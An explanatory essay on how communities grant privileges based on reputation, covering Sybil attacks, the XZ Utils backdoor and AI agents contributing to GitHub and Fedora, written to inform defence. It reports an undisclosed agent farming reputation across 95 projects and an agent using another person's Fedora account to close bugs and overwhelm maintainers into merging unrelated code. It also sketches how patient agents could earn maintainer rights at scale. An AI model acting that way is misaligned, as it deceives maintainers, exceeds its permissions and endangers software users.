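# Reputation-earned privileges in communities that mix humans and AI agents

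## How communities turn reputation into power, and what cheap agents change

Many online communities let members do more as they build up a record. On a typical discussion forum, a newcomer can read and post, while someone with months of popular posts can also vote, retitle other people's threads or hide posts. A member's *reputation* is the community's public history or score of how others received their past conduct. A *privilege* is anything a member may do only after meeting a condition, and a good reputation is one of the most common conditions. Open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read and copy, work similarly but rely less on scores. An outsider proposes a change in a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, who has the right to accept changes and often to publish releases, decides whether to accept it. Outsiders who repeatedly submit sound pull requests sometimes become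 maintainers.

Communities designed these arrangements for people, but some of their members are now *AI agents*, programs that run on a language model and act on a site by themselves, with or without a person approving each step. An agent's *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and could be held responsible for what it does. Agents can write posts and fix bugs, and earn reputation for both, and a single operator can run hundreds of them. Whether reputation earned this way should give an agent the same powers as a person depends on what the community used reputation for.

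### Why a record can replace acquaintance

In a small town, people learn whom to trust through repeated dealings and gossip. In *Reputation Systems*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) asked how strangers on the early web could do so without either. Their main example was the auction site eBay, where buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale, and a running total appeared beside each screen name. A buyer who would never deal with a seller again could still punish bad conduct, because later buyers would see the rating. Resnick and colleagues call this effect the "shadow of the future", a phrase they take from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The effect depends on members who stay long enough to expect further dealings, a way to collect and publish feedback, and people who use that feedback to decide whom to trust.

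Granting powers based on a member's record extends the same idea. A large site cannot interview its members and usually does not know their legal names, but anyone can look up their scores. Communities assume that earning a good record takes enough effort to screen out people who do not care about the community, and that the fear of losing that record will restrain members once they have powers. Offline, as Resnick and colleagues put it, a person's standing in church or civic life served as a "valuable hostage".

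They acknowledged that people hold back negative ratings for fear of retaliation, that groups of sellers can praise one another, and that anyone can shed an old record by registering again under a new name. They wrote that such systems "shouldn't work in theory", though in 2000 the systems seemed to work reasonably well.

Judging members by their records becomes more appealing as the amount to check grows, and volunteers do much of the checking. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), a researcher who also moderates a history forum on Reddit, describes keeping communities human as a new and gruelling job that generative AI has added to moderators' work. Gilbert cites estimates that AI produces around 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and credits volunteer moderators with part of the difference.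 Agents add to the work, which is a reason to hand more of it to members with good records, but they also make good records easier to get.

### From posting to power over others

Discourse, forum software that thousands of communities use, has unusually explicit rules for earning privileges. *Understanding Discourse Trust Levels* (Atwood, 2018), a guide that Discourse updated in December 2025, describes five levels with default thresholds that each forum's administrators can change. An account at level 0 can post a little but cannot flag others' posts. To reach level 1 and gain the right to flag, it must view five topics, read thirty posts and spend ten minutes reading. Level 2 requires, among other things, visits on fifteen days, an hour of reading and at least one like from another user.

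To reach level 3, a member must have visited on half of the previous 100 days. In that period they must also have replied in ten topics, received twenty likes, given thirty, read a good deal, and drawn no more than five confirmed flags for spam or abuse. Members who later fall below these marks drop back to level 2. A single spam flag from a level 3 member immediately hides a level 0 member's post, and enough such flags from different members automatically silence the post's author. Members reach level 4 only when staff promote them by hand, and they can then edit every post and close any topic.

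Early privileges on that ladder, such as uploading an image, affect a member's own posts, while later ones, such as hiding a newcomer's post, affect other people. A privilege over other members' work or standing is an *oversight power*. These powers include approving, deleting, blocking, granting rights, and rating that decides what readers see. A like that only adds to a tally is harmless enough, but where votes bury comments, each vote is a small share of an oversight power, and anyone who controls a hundred votes holds a large share. Granting rights is the most dangerous of these powers because whoever holds it can promote accomplices.

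The level 3 conditions measure attendance, reading and approval. Discourse tries to stop two friends from promoting each other by requiring the twenty likes to come from at least four users on at least five different days. Four cooperating accounts can still meet this requirement, and Atwood's guide warns administrators to watch for members who trade likes.

### One party behind many names

Any community that counts votes or endorsements assumes that different accounts belong to different people. In a *Sybil attack*, a term from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), one party exploits that assumption to gain influence by controlling many accounts that pass as separate members. A *sockpuppet* is a single extra account that hides who runs it, often to evade a ban or fake agreement.

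Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer networks that keep copies of a file on several computers in case some of them are hostile. In the formal model, computers get information about one another only through messages, the network delivers every message, no attacker can break standard cryptography, and no trusted authority certifies that each identity belongs to a separate party. Under those assumptions, a stranger can prove that it is distinct only by using some resource, such as processing time or storage, or by getting accepted members to vouch for it.

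Attackers can get false identities through both routes. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass a resource test under ρ identities. If the tests do not all happen at once, the number is unlimited, because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each new identity. If the network accepts any identity vouched for by q accepted identities, then q attackers acting together can create unlimited false identities, and so can one attacker with the resources of q + 1 ordinary participants. Even a very weak attacker can create some if honest participants test identities at different times. With 1,000 participants and five vouchers per identity, Douceur's formula gives 200 false identities. Preventing all this would require nearly equal resources for everyone, simultaneous validation across the whole network, and more required vouchers than there are failures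 in the system. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic at large scale.

A forum has an owner, who could act as the authority that is missing in Douceur's theorems about computers. Most owners check only an email address or a phone number, though, and neither shows that a person holds only one account. The remaining safeguard is the labour of earning a record, which serves as a resource test. Among people, that test came surprisingly close to Douceur's condition of equal resources, since nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) says that reliance on human labour had likewise limited the scale and quality of online deception in general.

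Someone who runs AI agents can put in as many hours as their budget allows. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect that a single adversary could run thousands of personas around the clock, each with a lasting identity and memory. Their posting rhythms could vary enough to evade detectors that look for synchrony. The researchers present this as possible with current techniques, and they separate documented trends from projections.

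Communities have tried to make vouching more reliable by giving the voucher something to lose. In a *web of trust*, members vouch for one another and software computes trust from the links. Some designs limit how much trust can flow through any one member. An *invite tree* is a public record of who invited whom, which lets a community hold inviters responsible for the people they invite.

### The price of free new names

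Douceur's attacker holds many names at once. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to analyze the different damage done by a person who holds one name at a time and drops it when its reputation goes bad.

In a large population, players meet in random pairs every round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheats get nothing. Players occasionally cheat by mistake. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives. The full history of every name is public, but players can change names for free, and nobody can tell a newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names.

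If names were permanent, a simple rule would keep nearly everyone honest: cheat only against those who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails when names are free, because an offender can come back as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. A convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" still works. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, newcomers put up with it, and veterans follow the convention because they don't want to go through that again.

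The average payoff per round is then 1 − α/(2 − α), where 1 would be full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better, provided that α is below 0.3, errors are rare and the population is large enough that errors occur in practically every round. If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings and the society loses about 5% of the payoff from full cooperation. The loss is modest overall, but it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. The result shows that when players can change names freely, a community cannot sustain as much cooperation if it treats newcomers as well as veterans, even if most newcomers are honest. It is sometimes misremembered as a proof that newcomers are untrustworthy.

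An entry fee can serve as dues in place of abuse, but Friedman and Resnick's objection to fees also has some force for agents. They imagine poor players, to whom a fee matters a hundred times as much as it does to rich ones. A fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating and paying again keeps the poor out. An operator whose agents earn their standing with computing time is, for this purpose, a very rich player. If a community raises the number of posts a newcomer must write, a person with an hour to spare on Sundays will give up long before the operator does.

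Their preferred remedy was a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary would give each person a single pseudonym per community, using a cryptographic signature that keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. The personhood credentials of Adler and colleagues are a modern version. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder appears under a separate, unlinkable pseudonym on each service. This would restore a cap on the number of accounts, but a credential holder could still let an agent use the account.

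### What it costs to buy a privilege

Impossibility results say little about whether anyone will bother to attack. Margolin and Levine (2008), in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, treated it as a business decision: the attack pays only when the value of the goal, divided by the cost of identities, exceeds a critical figure that depends on the system. For a community that grants powers by record, a rougher version will do. A privilege is safe from a purchaser only if

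accounts needed × cost of each account > what the power is worth to the purchaser.

Suppose twenty accounts with voting rights can decide which product tops a forum's list of recommendations, and a seller values the top spot at $10,000. Each account needs a phone number, and earning the right to vote takes 40 hours of helpful posting. All of these figures are invented.

| Invented figures | People write the posts | Agents write the posts | Agents, five accounts per phone number |
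|---|---|---|---|
| Work per account | $600 (40 hours at $15) | $6 of computing | $6 of computing |
| Phone number per account | $4 | $4 | $0.80 |
| Twenty accounts | $12,080 | $200 | $136 |
| Seller's gain from a $10,000 prize | −$2,080 | $9,800 | $9,864 |

Buying the votes is slightly unprofitable with human labour, but with agents the seller can spend $200 on 20 accounts, at $10 each, to get $10,000. To make the purchase unprofitable again, the forum would have to require more than 1,000 agreeing votes, which no honest group of members could gather, or raise the cost of an account above $500, which few honest members would pay.

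The last column shows a flaw in the simple multiplication. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) points out that one resource can often serve several accounts. If a phone number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then g accounts cost K × ⌈g/m⌉ + gc, with g/m rounded up, instead of g(K + c). Using published prices for phone verification, the paper finds that the per-account estimate overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A low enough cap on accounts per number removes the discount without raising the cost for a person with one account.

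When people did the work, sharing costs between accounts saved little. In the invented example, it would have cut the bill from $12,080 to $12,016, because accounts could not share the cost of labour. Once labour is cheap, the costs they can share make up much of the bill.

Getting a fake account through a text-message check costs little, though the account comes with no reputation. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what vendors charge for this service. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

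Accounts with a history are also for sale. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of repurposed YouTube accounts, counted 25,404 listings for social media accounts on one marketplace, with asking prices totaling $366.7 million. Asking prices overstate what buyers pay. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed amount totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Buyers there mostly want an audience, so these sales are a poor guide to what a vote or an editing right would sell for. They do show that people who practice *reputation farming*, making contributions mainly to collect standing they can later use or sell, have a place to sell it.

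The test has two limits. A power that lasts for years is worth more than a single vote, so the right-hand side depends on how quickly the community notices abuse and takes the power back. Also, a privilege that passes the test is safe only from people seeking a profit. Someone who holds a grudge or works for a government may spend more to get the power than it is worth to anyone else.

### Thirty days for one account, thirty days for a thousand

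Many sites add a waiting period, which seems like a burden because people find it hard to wait. If a site grants votes after 30 days of membership, an operator who opens one account on 1 March has one vote on 31 March, while an operator who opens a thousand has a thousand votes. Both have waited 30 days, but the second operator has waited only about 43 minutes per account. Maleki and colleagues leave timing out of their model, but the logic of sharing still applies because any number of accounts can wait out the same 30 days.

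Requiring activity during the wait used to help, because someone who gave each of a thousand accounts five minutes a day would need 83 hours a day. Agents can do that work in parallel, so the operator once again only has to pay for computing. A wait still gives other members time to notice something odd, and it slows down a banned member who has no spare account. It doesn't slow down an operator who already has a stock of old accounts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) notes that a determined adversary can get round checks on account age by buying accounts that are years old and have a believable history.

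### False, hostile and borrowed reputation

A member can pass every threshold and still be the wrong person to trust, and the remedy depends on how that came about.

*False reputation* is a record that does not come from other members' honest judgement. An operator can create it by having their accounts like, endorse or vouch for one another until all of them qualify. Checking whether the endorsers are independent helps to catch this, but the number of accounts is weak evidence of independence because one person can run many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Running 88 agents is not deceptive in itself, but it becomes so when a site counts their approval as that of 88 members.

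In the case of *true reputation with hostile intent*, a member earns deserved praise for good work, then abuses the power that follows. Checking the endorsements finds nothing because they are sound, and a clean record proves little about how someone will use a power they have never had. The remaining safeguard is the member's fear of losing the record, but the theory behind it is weakest in this case. Friedman and Resnick assume that players do not know in advance when they will leave, and they acknowledge that people who choose when to leave have a reason to cheat just before they go. A reputation farmer does choose when to leave. If agents did the work, the farmer also loses very little and may have other accounts at the same stage. Until the abuse happens, the community benefits from the farmer's contributions and has little reason to regret granting the power.

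*Borrowed reputation* is standing that a person has earned and an agent uses, as when the person lets the agent post, review or approve under their name. Levine, Shields and Margolin, in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, describe the general form, in which several individuals share the credentials of one identity. This is the reverse of a Sybil attack because many actors use one name, so limiting each person to one account does not prevent it. The sale of an old account has the same structure, though a sudden change in behaviour may reveal the new owner. *Account-History Features* gives the example of six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages.

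A person who lends an account to an agent can still be found and has a real record to lose, unlike the owner of a thousand sockpuppets. But that record may no longer predict how the account will behave. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, observe that classical reputation scores assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with an operator who replaces an agent's code. A maintainer's ten years of careful reviews are evidence about the maintainer, but much weaker evidence about the program now approving pull requests under that name, and weaker still once the operator replaces that program with another.

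## Open-source code: the XZ Utils backdoor and AI contributors on GitHub

Maintainers of open-source software hold an unusually strong oversight power. They can change code that runs on the computers of people who, for the most part, have never heard of the project. Promoting outsiders to maintainer because of their past work assumes that good work is a sign of good intentions.

In March 2024, a developer discovered that a maintainer of XZ Utils, a file-compression program found on most Linux systems, had added a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to run commands on other people's machines. The maintainer had spent more than two years earning the access needed to add it. The attack happened before AI agents could do that kind of work, and it is the best-documented case of someone with hostile intent earning a genuine reputation.

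### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

Lasse Collin, with some helpers, designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and he still maintained the software as an unpaid hobby in 2021. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a first patch (a small proposed change), which added a settings file for text editors. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a reconstruction from public emails and code records, lists a second patch a month later that fixed an apparent problem with building the software. More patches followed, and they look fine even in hindsight. Collin first merged a change by Tan in February 2022.

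In April, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that one of Tan's patches still hadn't been merged. Collin had already accepted four others. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz was still maintained. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan had been helping privately and might take on a bigger role. In June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy and asked why he didn't hand the project over. The next day, Kumar publicly asked Tan why Tan couldn't merge the patch personally. A week later, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

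The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses in these threads had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. The accounts were probably sockpuppets used to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

By 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Tan was merging changes directly. According to The Intercept (2024), a co-maintainer could add code without anyone else's approval. Tan first published a release of the software in March 2023. Two days later, Tan changed the settings of a Google service that automatically tests open-source software so that its bug reports went to Tan. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to a host that Tan controlled.

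Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, in files that reviewers had little reason to read closely, and released it the next day. Then the lobbying started again. Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new version into that Linux distribution, and an account named "Hans Jansen" asked Debian, another distribution, to adopt an updated release. More accounts with no other trace online supported Jansen's request.

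On 28 March, the software developer Andres Freund privately warned Debian and other distributions about the backdoor, and he posted the warning publicly the next day. By then, the backdoored version had reached test editions of both Debian and Fedora. Tan's record played no part in the discovery, which came from Freund's weeks of looking into odd behaviour on test installations of Debian, including logins that used too much processing time.

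### What two years of good patches proved

Collin reviewed Tan's early patches, and they worked. Review shows whether a change is sound, but someone who plans to attack later has every reason to send only sound changes until then. Waiting another year before granting merge rights would not have helped much, because Collin would probably have received another year of useful patches.

One warning sign appeared outside the project. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (Boehs, 2024) describes an early change that Tan's account proposed to libarchive, a library for reading archive files. The account described the change as adding text to an error message, but it also replaced a safe printing function with an unsafe one. The libarchive maintainers merged it without discussion. To notice this, Collin would have had to look up Tan's work on another project and reread a change that its maintainers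 had already accepted. Anyone who only counted merged contributions would have counted this one in Tan's favour.

The pressure from Kumar and Ens was an unusual form of false reputation because they hardly praised Tan. They persuaded Collin that users were unhappy and wanted a second maintainer, and Tan was the only candidate. A quick search would have shown that Kumar and Ens had no history, but communities rarely check the backgrounds of people who complain. Collin might have wondered who they were if they had vouched for Tan.

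Tan also had little reason to fear ruining the name, which existed for this attack. Once Tan had been promoted, the checks that projects run on outsiders were no longer an obstacle. Feross Aboukhadijeh, founder of the security company Socket, told Duo that the attacker was "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish this", which made the attack very hard to catch.

The attack also appears to have been worth the money. As the previous section explained, a privilege is safe only if earning it costs more than the power is worth. Suppose that Tan's part took 20 hours a week at $100 an hour. Both figures are invented, and probably too high. Over the 121 weeks between the first patch and the backdoor, the work would have cost $242,000. Secret access to a large share of the world's servers would be worth far more than that to a government or a criminal group. Most projects were protected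 because few people had the skill and patience to do this even once, let alone to many projects at the same time.

### Kai Gritun: 103 pull requests in two weeks

On 1 February 2026, an account named "Kai Gritun" appeared on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Within two weeks, it had opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects, and maintainers had merged some of them. Its profile did not disclose that it was an AI agent.

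CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that Nolan Lawson, who works for Socket and maintains a database called PouchDB, received an email from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent able to write and ship code. It offered to contribute and cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", a popular open-source agent program, as its credentials. The maintainers who reviewed its code on GitHub had no notice that it was an AI agent.

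Socket reported no malicious code in any of these contributions. It warned that an agent that can collect merged work this quickly could use it to win trust in important projects, and that an attacker could then exploit that trust. CSO Online's headline calls the activity "reputation farming". That term fits what the agent did with its merged work, though nobody has shown that its operator planned any harm. An operator who wanted paid work, or was just curious how far the agent would get, might have done the same.

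Kai Gritun's record was broader and shallower than Tan's. Kai Gritun opened about seven pull requests a day, but barely more than one per project. Tan worked on one project for 14 months, helped its maintainer in private, and gained the right to merge and publish. None of the 95 projects is known to have given Kai Gritun any such right. A few merged fixes show that the agent can fix small things, but a maintainer who hands over a project on that basis is careless, whether or not AI is involved.

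This is little comfort, because an operator can tell an agent to be patient. The hard part of the XZ attack was doing steady, competent work for one tired volunteer over many months, and an agent could now do much of that work. Since waiting periods overlap, an operator could build trust in 95 projects in the 14 months Tan spent on one. Suppose each attempt had a 2% chance of ending in merge rights, again an invented figure, and that the attempts were independent. The chance that at least one of the 95 succeeds would be 1 − 0.98⁹⁵, or about 85%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since maintainers compare notes and one exposure could ruin the rest, but an attacker who needs only one success would still gain a lot from trying many projects at once.

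Kai Gritun also attracted attention that a careful attacker would avoid. Lawson learned that it was an AI agent because it wrote to him and said so. An agent that kept quiet and sent one decent fix a month to each of a few dozen projects would look like many other contributors.

### The Fedora agent and a ten-year-old account

Three months later, an agent caused trouble in Fedora using an account that already had a history. On 27 May 2026, the Fedora developer Adam Williamson wrote to a contributor, Nathan Giovannini, copying the project's developer and testing lists. An unsupervised AI system appeared to be using Giovannini's account on Fedora's bug tracker, and Williamson described the results as "kind of erratic".

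*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (Brockmeier, 2026) traces the account's activity on the bug tracker back to at least 2016 and its part in project discussions to 2018. The account had never been very active, but it belonged to groups that could reassign and close bug reports. Williamson dated the first suspicious changes to 7 April. From the middle of May, the agent assigned dozens of bugs to the account, although Giovannini did not maintain the affected software and so couldn't fix them in Fedora. The agent closed some reports as soon as it had sent a proposed fix elsewhere, and others with comments that repeated the original complaint or confidently gave doubtful advice.

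The agent also sent code to other projects from at least two GitHub accounts. It described one pull request to Anaconda, Fedora's installer, as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but the change seemed unrelated to that bug. When maintainers objected, the agent replied with generated justifications until, in Williamson's words, it had "overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The Anaconda team later found that two of the agent's pull requests had gone into version 45.5, published the day before Williamson's message. The team reverted the changes, and one member suggested withdrawing that build as a precaution. Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora contributor, removed the account from all its groups.

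Giovannini replied that someone had stolen his credentials and that he hadn't been behind the agent. But the GitHub account that the reply gave as genuine was an hour old, and the new emails did not read like Giovannini's earlier ones. Williamson said he couldn't tell whether the theft had happened and was over, there had been no theft, or an attacker was still writing the emails. He added that nothing he had found so far looked outright malicious.

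Either way, the agent was using someone else's reputation, whether lent or stolen. That reputation let it close other people's bug reports, but the Anaconda pull request came from a separate GitHub account. Persistence got that code merged, with little or no help from the older account's ten-year history. Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team wrote that the sender had at first looked like an eager new contributor, whose replies seemed a bit odd but always plausible. He added that an automated attempt at an XZ-style attack might look very similar in its early stages.

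Fedora already had a policy on AI-assisted contributions. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the policy holds the human contributor accountable and requires disclosure. This works when a person admits to running the agent, but in this case the person named on the account denied it and the project had no way to check.

The obvious remedy for account theft is to require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Fedora's developers discussed making this compulsory after the XZ attack, but only a recommendation for packagers with the broadest rights resulted. When they debated it again in June 2026, some complained that the login tools were not ready. Williamson replied that the project should require the second step anyway, even if the experience was bad. Another developer pointed out that the agent had acted mainly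 on the bug tracker, which has separate logins and might not support a second step. Better logins would also not prevent a contributor from willingly letting an agent use an account.

### Padding a GitHub history

People were inflating their records on GitHub well before agents could do it for them. In June 2024, three months after the XZ discovery, Bennett Pursell of the Linux Foundation passed on reports that accounts were approving or commenting on old, closed issues and pull requests. (An issue is a public bug report or feature request.) This activity appeared on the accounts' profiles and made their owners look like contributors. Pursell suggested that projects lock old discussions. Alan Coopersmith forwarded the warning to a security mailing list, where Solar Designer (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, objected to locking because late follow-ups are sometimes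 useful and belong next to the original report.

The same message describes a better trick. The Linux kernel takes changes by email, and its page on GitHub is only a copy. On 31 March 2024, a kernel developer emailed a set of changes to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. About two hours later, an unrelated person copied the changes into a pull request on GitHub. When Torvalds accepted the emailed version and the GitHub copy updated, GitHub matched the identical code and marked the pull request as merged. Anyone browsing would think Torvalds had accepted that person's work.

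Most people who pad a GitHub profile probably aren't planning an attack. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" because recruiters use GitHub profiles to find and screen candidates. A job-seeker can ask a language model to pick some well-known projects, find faults in them and propose fixes, without ever having used the software. Neil, an open-source maintainer, says the cynical part of him blames this for much of the increase in contributions. If he is right, maintainers face many people who farm reputation for ordinary reasons, and an attacker doing the same can easily hide among them.

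### GitHub's limits and their exemptions

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023, and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* blames the imbalance between generating a pull request, which anyone can now do in seconds, and reviewing one, which takes as much work as before. During 2026, GitHub gave projects several ways to restrict outsiders. In the table, a collaborator is someone whom a project has given write access, the right to change its code directly.

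| Date in 2026 | What a project can do | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| February | Accept pull requests only from collaborators, or turn them off | Collaborators, under the first option |
| 17 June | Limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once | Anyone on the project's bypass list |
| 29 June | Let only collaborators open issues | Collaborators |
| 6 August | Set the June limit for all of an organisation's projects together | As for the June limit |
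| 28 October | Exempt outsiders from the limit automatically | Accounts above a chosen age, or with enough merged pull requests in the project |

The June limit is the most interesting of these because it reduces the demands on maintainers' attention without shutting anyone out. GitHub (2026) explains that an outsider who reaches the limit must close a pull request, or get one merged, before opening another, though drafts don't count. An agent's pull requests count towards the limit of the user it works for, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, so an operator can't get round the limit simply by saying that an agent opened them. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) presents the August change as a way to apply one policy across an organization.

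Limits on pull requests help against a single contributor who floods a single project. Lamb (2026) says in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that the data-processing project DataFusion adopted them after individual contributors sent more than ten pull requests in a day. They help much less against an account like Kai Gritun, which spread 103 pull requests over 95 projects. A limit of one per project would have held back at most eight of them. GitHub acknowledges that a per-project limit "does nothing" about someone who works across hundreds of projects, and said it was exploring controls that would address this.

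The exemptions turn the limits into a small reputation system. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that users wanted finer controls and that GitHub planned to respond by using signals such as account age, merged work and membership of an organisation. Chiang's column on open-source projects narrowing access for outsiders, *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (2026), reports that GitHub added the first two in October.

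Account age is as weak a signal here as any other waiting period. Merged work in the same project is better, because someone there had to accept it and an operator can't reuse one project's approval in another. It still only shows that some past changes were acceptable, and Tan would have qualified within months. This weakness matters less when an exemption only lets someone queue more work for review, but it would matter a great deal if projects used the same signals to grant merge rights.

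### Projects that stop taking outside code

MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the maintainers of the drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue refuse all pull requests from outsiders, partly because AI usually writes them, and prefer to run their own agents. Other projects let outsiders contribute but use a team of agents to sort the incoming requests, reproduce the bug, and write and review a fix, which a person then merges. Vercel, a web-hosting company, built such a system for its AI SDK project, which had almost 800 open pull requests and over 1,000 open issues by late June 2026. Ghostty, a terminal program, takes contributions by invitation, and its creator's Vouch software lets trusted members vouch for newcomers.

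Outright bans on AI are less common. Chiang cites a website that tracks the AI policies of large or widely used projects. By 20 November 2026, it listed 221 projects, 24 of which banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

Several projects have also tried to remove the incentive. The networking tool curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. In the programme's early years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 the share was below 5%. Curl had no such trouble with pull requests, because no human needs to look at one until it has passed about 200 automated tests. Gooding (2026) reports in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* that the code-checking tool ESLint closed its scheme for paying contributors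 in November.

The main drawback of closing a project to outside contributions is that newcomers can no longer earn a track record. Lamb used to give new contributors priority because the projects needed people who could write code and teaching them was an investment in the community. He now plans to spend his reviewing time on people who use the software. He says he can refine AI-generated code himself and learns little from a contributor who passes review comments to an agent and pastes back the answer. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but maintainers have usually started out as new contributors.

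The XZ case shows why a shortage of maintainers is a security problem. Collin gave Jia Tan power over the project when he was exhausted and had no other volunteer. A project that turns every stranger away is safe from a similar attacker while its existing maintainers stay, but when one of them burns out, it will have few familiar people to choose from. Maintainers who run their own agents may need less help, which would give a helpful stranger less leverage. It is hard to say whether that benefit outweighs the loss of recruits, because these arrangements are only months old.

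### Who gets flagged as slop

The best count of unwanted AI contributions comes from Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. "AI slop" is the common name for low-value material that people generate in bulk with AI. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with a title or label containing a term such as "slop" or "ai spam", which maintainers often add themselves. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests, which 1,074 authors had opened between July 2024 and July 2026. They recorded who flagged and closed each one, and the reasons given.

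Projects closed 1,748 of the pull requests, or 97.9%, without merging them, half of these within about six hours. They merged 11, and 27 were still open. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which projects merged about 85%. This large gap is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because the sample includes only pull requests that maintainers had already marked as bad and so leaves out useful fixes from undisclosed agents.

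Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, and two of them, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python tool Click, received about 42% of the total. The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound, because other projects may use different words or close the pull request without comment. The monthly number of flagged pull requests rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and stayed near that level through July.

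The reasons for closing or flagging pull requests matter more to newcomers than the totals. Maintainers closed or flagged 82 because of the author's profile, for example when a new account opened several in a short time. An automated check in Transformers did the same to another 12, and it lists a new GitHub account among its common reasons. Transformers also forbids using generative AI in a first contribution. In 117 cases, maintainers' only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated. They gave no reason in 439 cases, mostly in the two largest projects.

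Raskin and colleagues warn that maintainers may be mistaking the work of inexperienced people for AI output. Only 13.9% of the pull requests disclosed AI use from the start, so maintainers often had to guess. The researchers are somewhat reassured that only 4.1% of authors protested, but a beginner whose first contribution is labelled "slop" may well leave without arguing. Raskin and colleagues also summarise a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which found that merge rates in 2025 fell for one-time contributors relative to everyone else.

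These restrictions resemble the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model. GitHub says it made them optional because they can fall disproportionately on well-meaning first-time contributors. One user called the February controls "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) and wanted GitHub to detect agents and let projects block those instead. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to turn outsiders away. The user's proposal would be fairer to people if detection worked, but Kai Gritun's profile looked like a person's, and 117 verdicts of "looks AI" are a weak basis for detection.

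### Fewer pull requests, the same trust problem

Chiang objects that these measures address the number of contributions but not the problem of trust. The malicious versions of XZ Utils and the packages infected by the Shai-Hulud worm were published from accounts that were already trusted, so a limit on outsiders would have stopped neither attack. Chiang worries that projects will mistake a shorter queue of contributions for a security measure, when they need more people to review code and better control over permissions.

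The objection is right about Tan. A limit of one open pull request would not have hindered someone who sent a patch every month or so, and a ban on AI-written code would have been irrelevant. An existing maintainer decided on each of Tan's promotions, and none of GitHub's new controls affects such decisions.

It overlooks, though, that too much work led to a bad decision about trust in both cases. Collin gave away merge rights when he could not keep up with the patches, and an Anaconda maintainer merged a useless change after the agent had worn them down with replies. Sockpuppets created some of the pressure on Collin, and the agent created most of the pressure on Anaconda. A limit that leaves maintainers time to read carefully, or to say no and stop replying, therefore offers some protection, even though it doesn't reveal anyone's motives.

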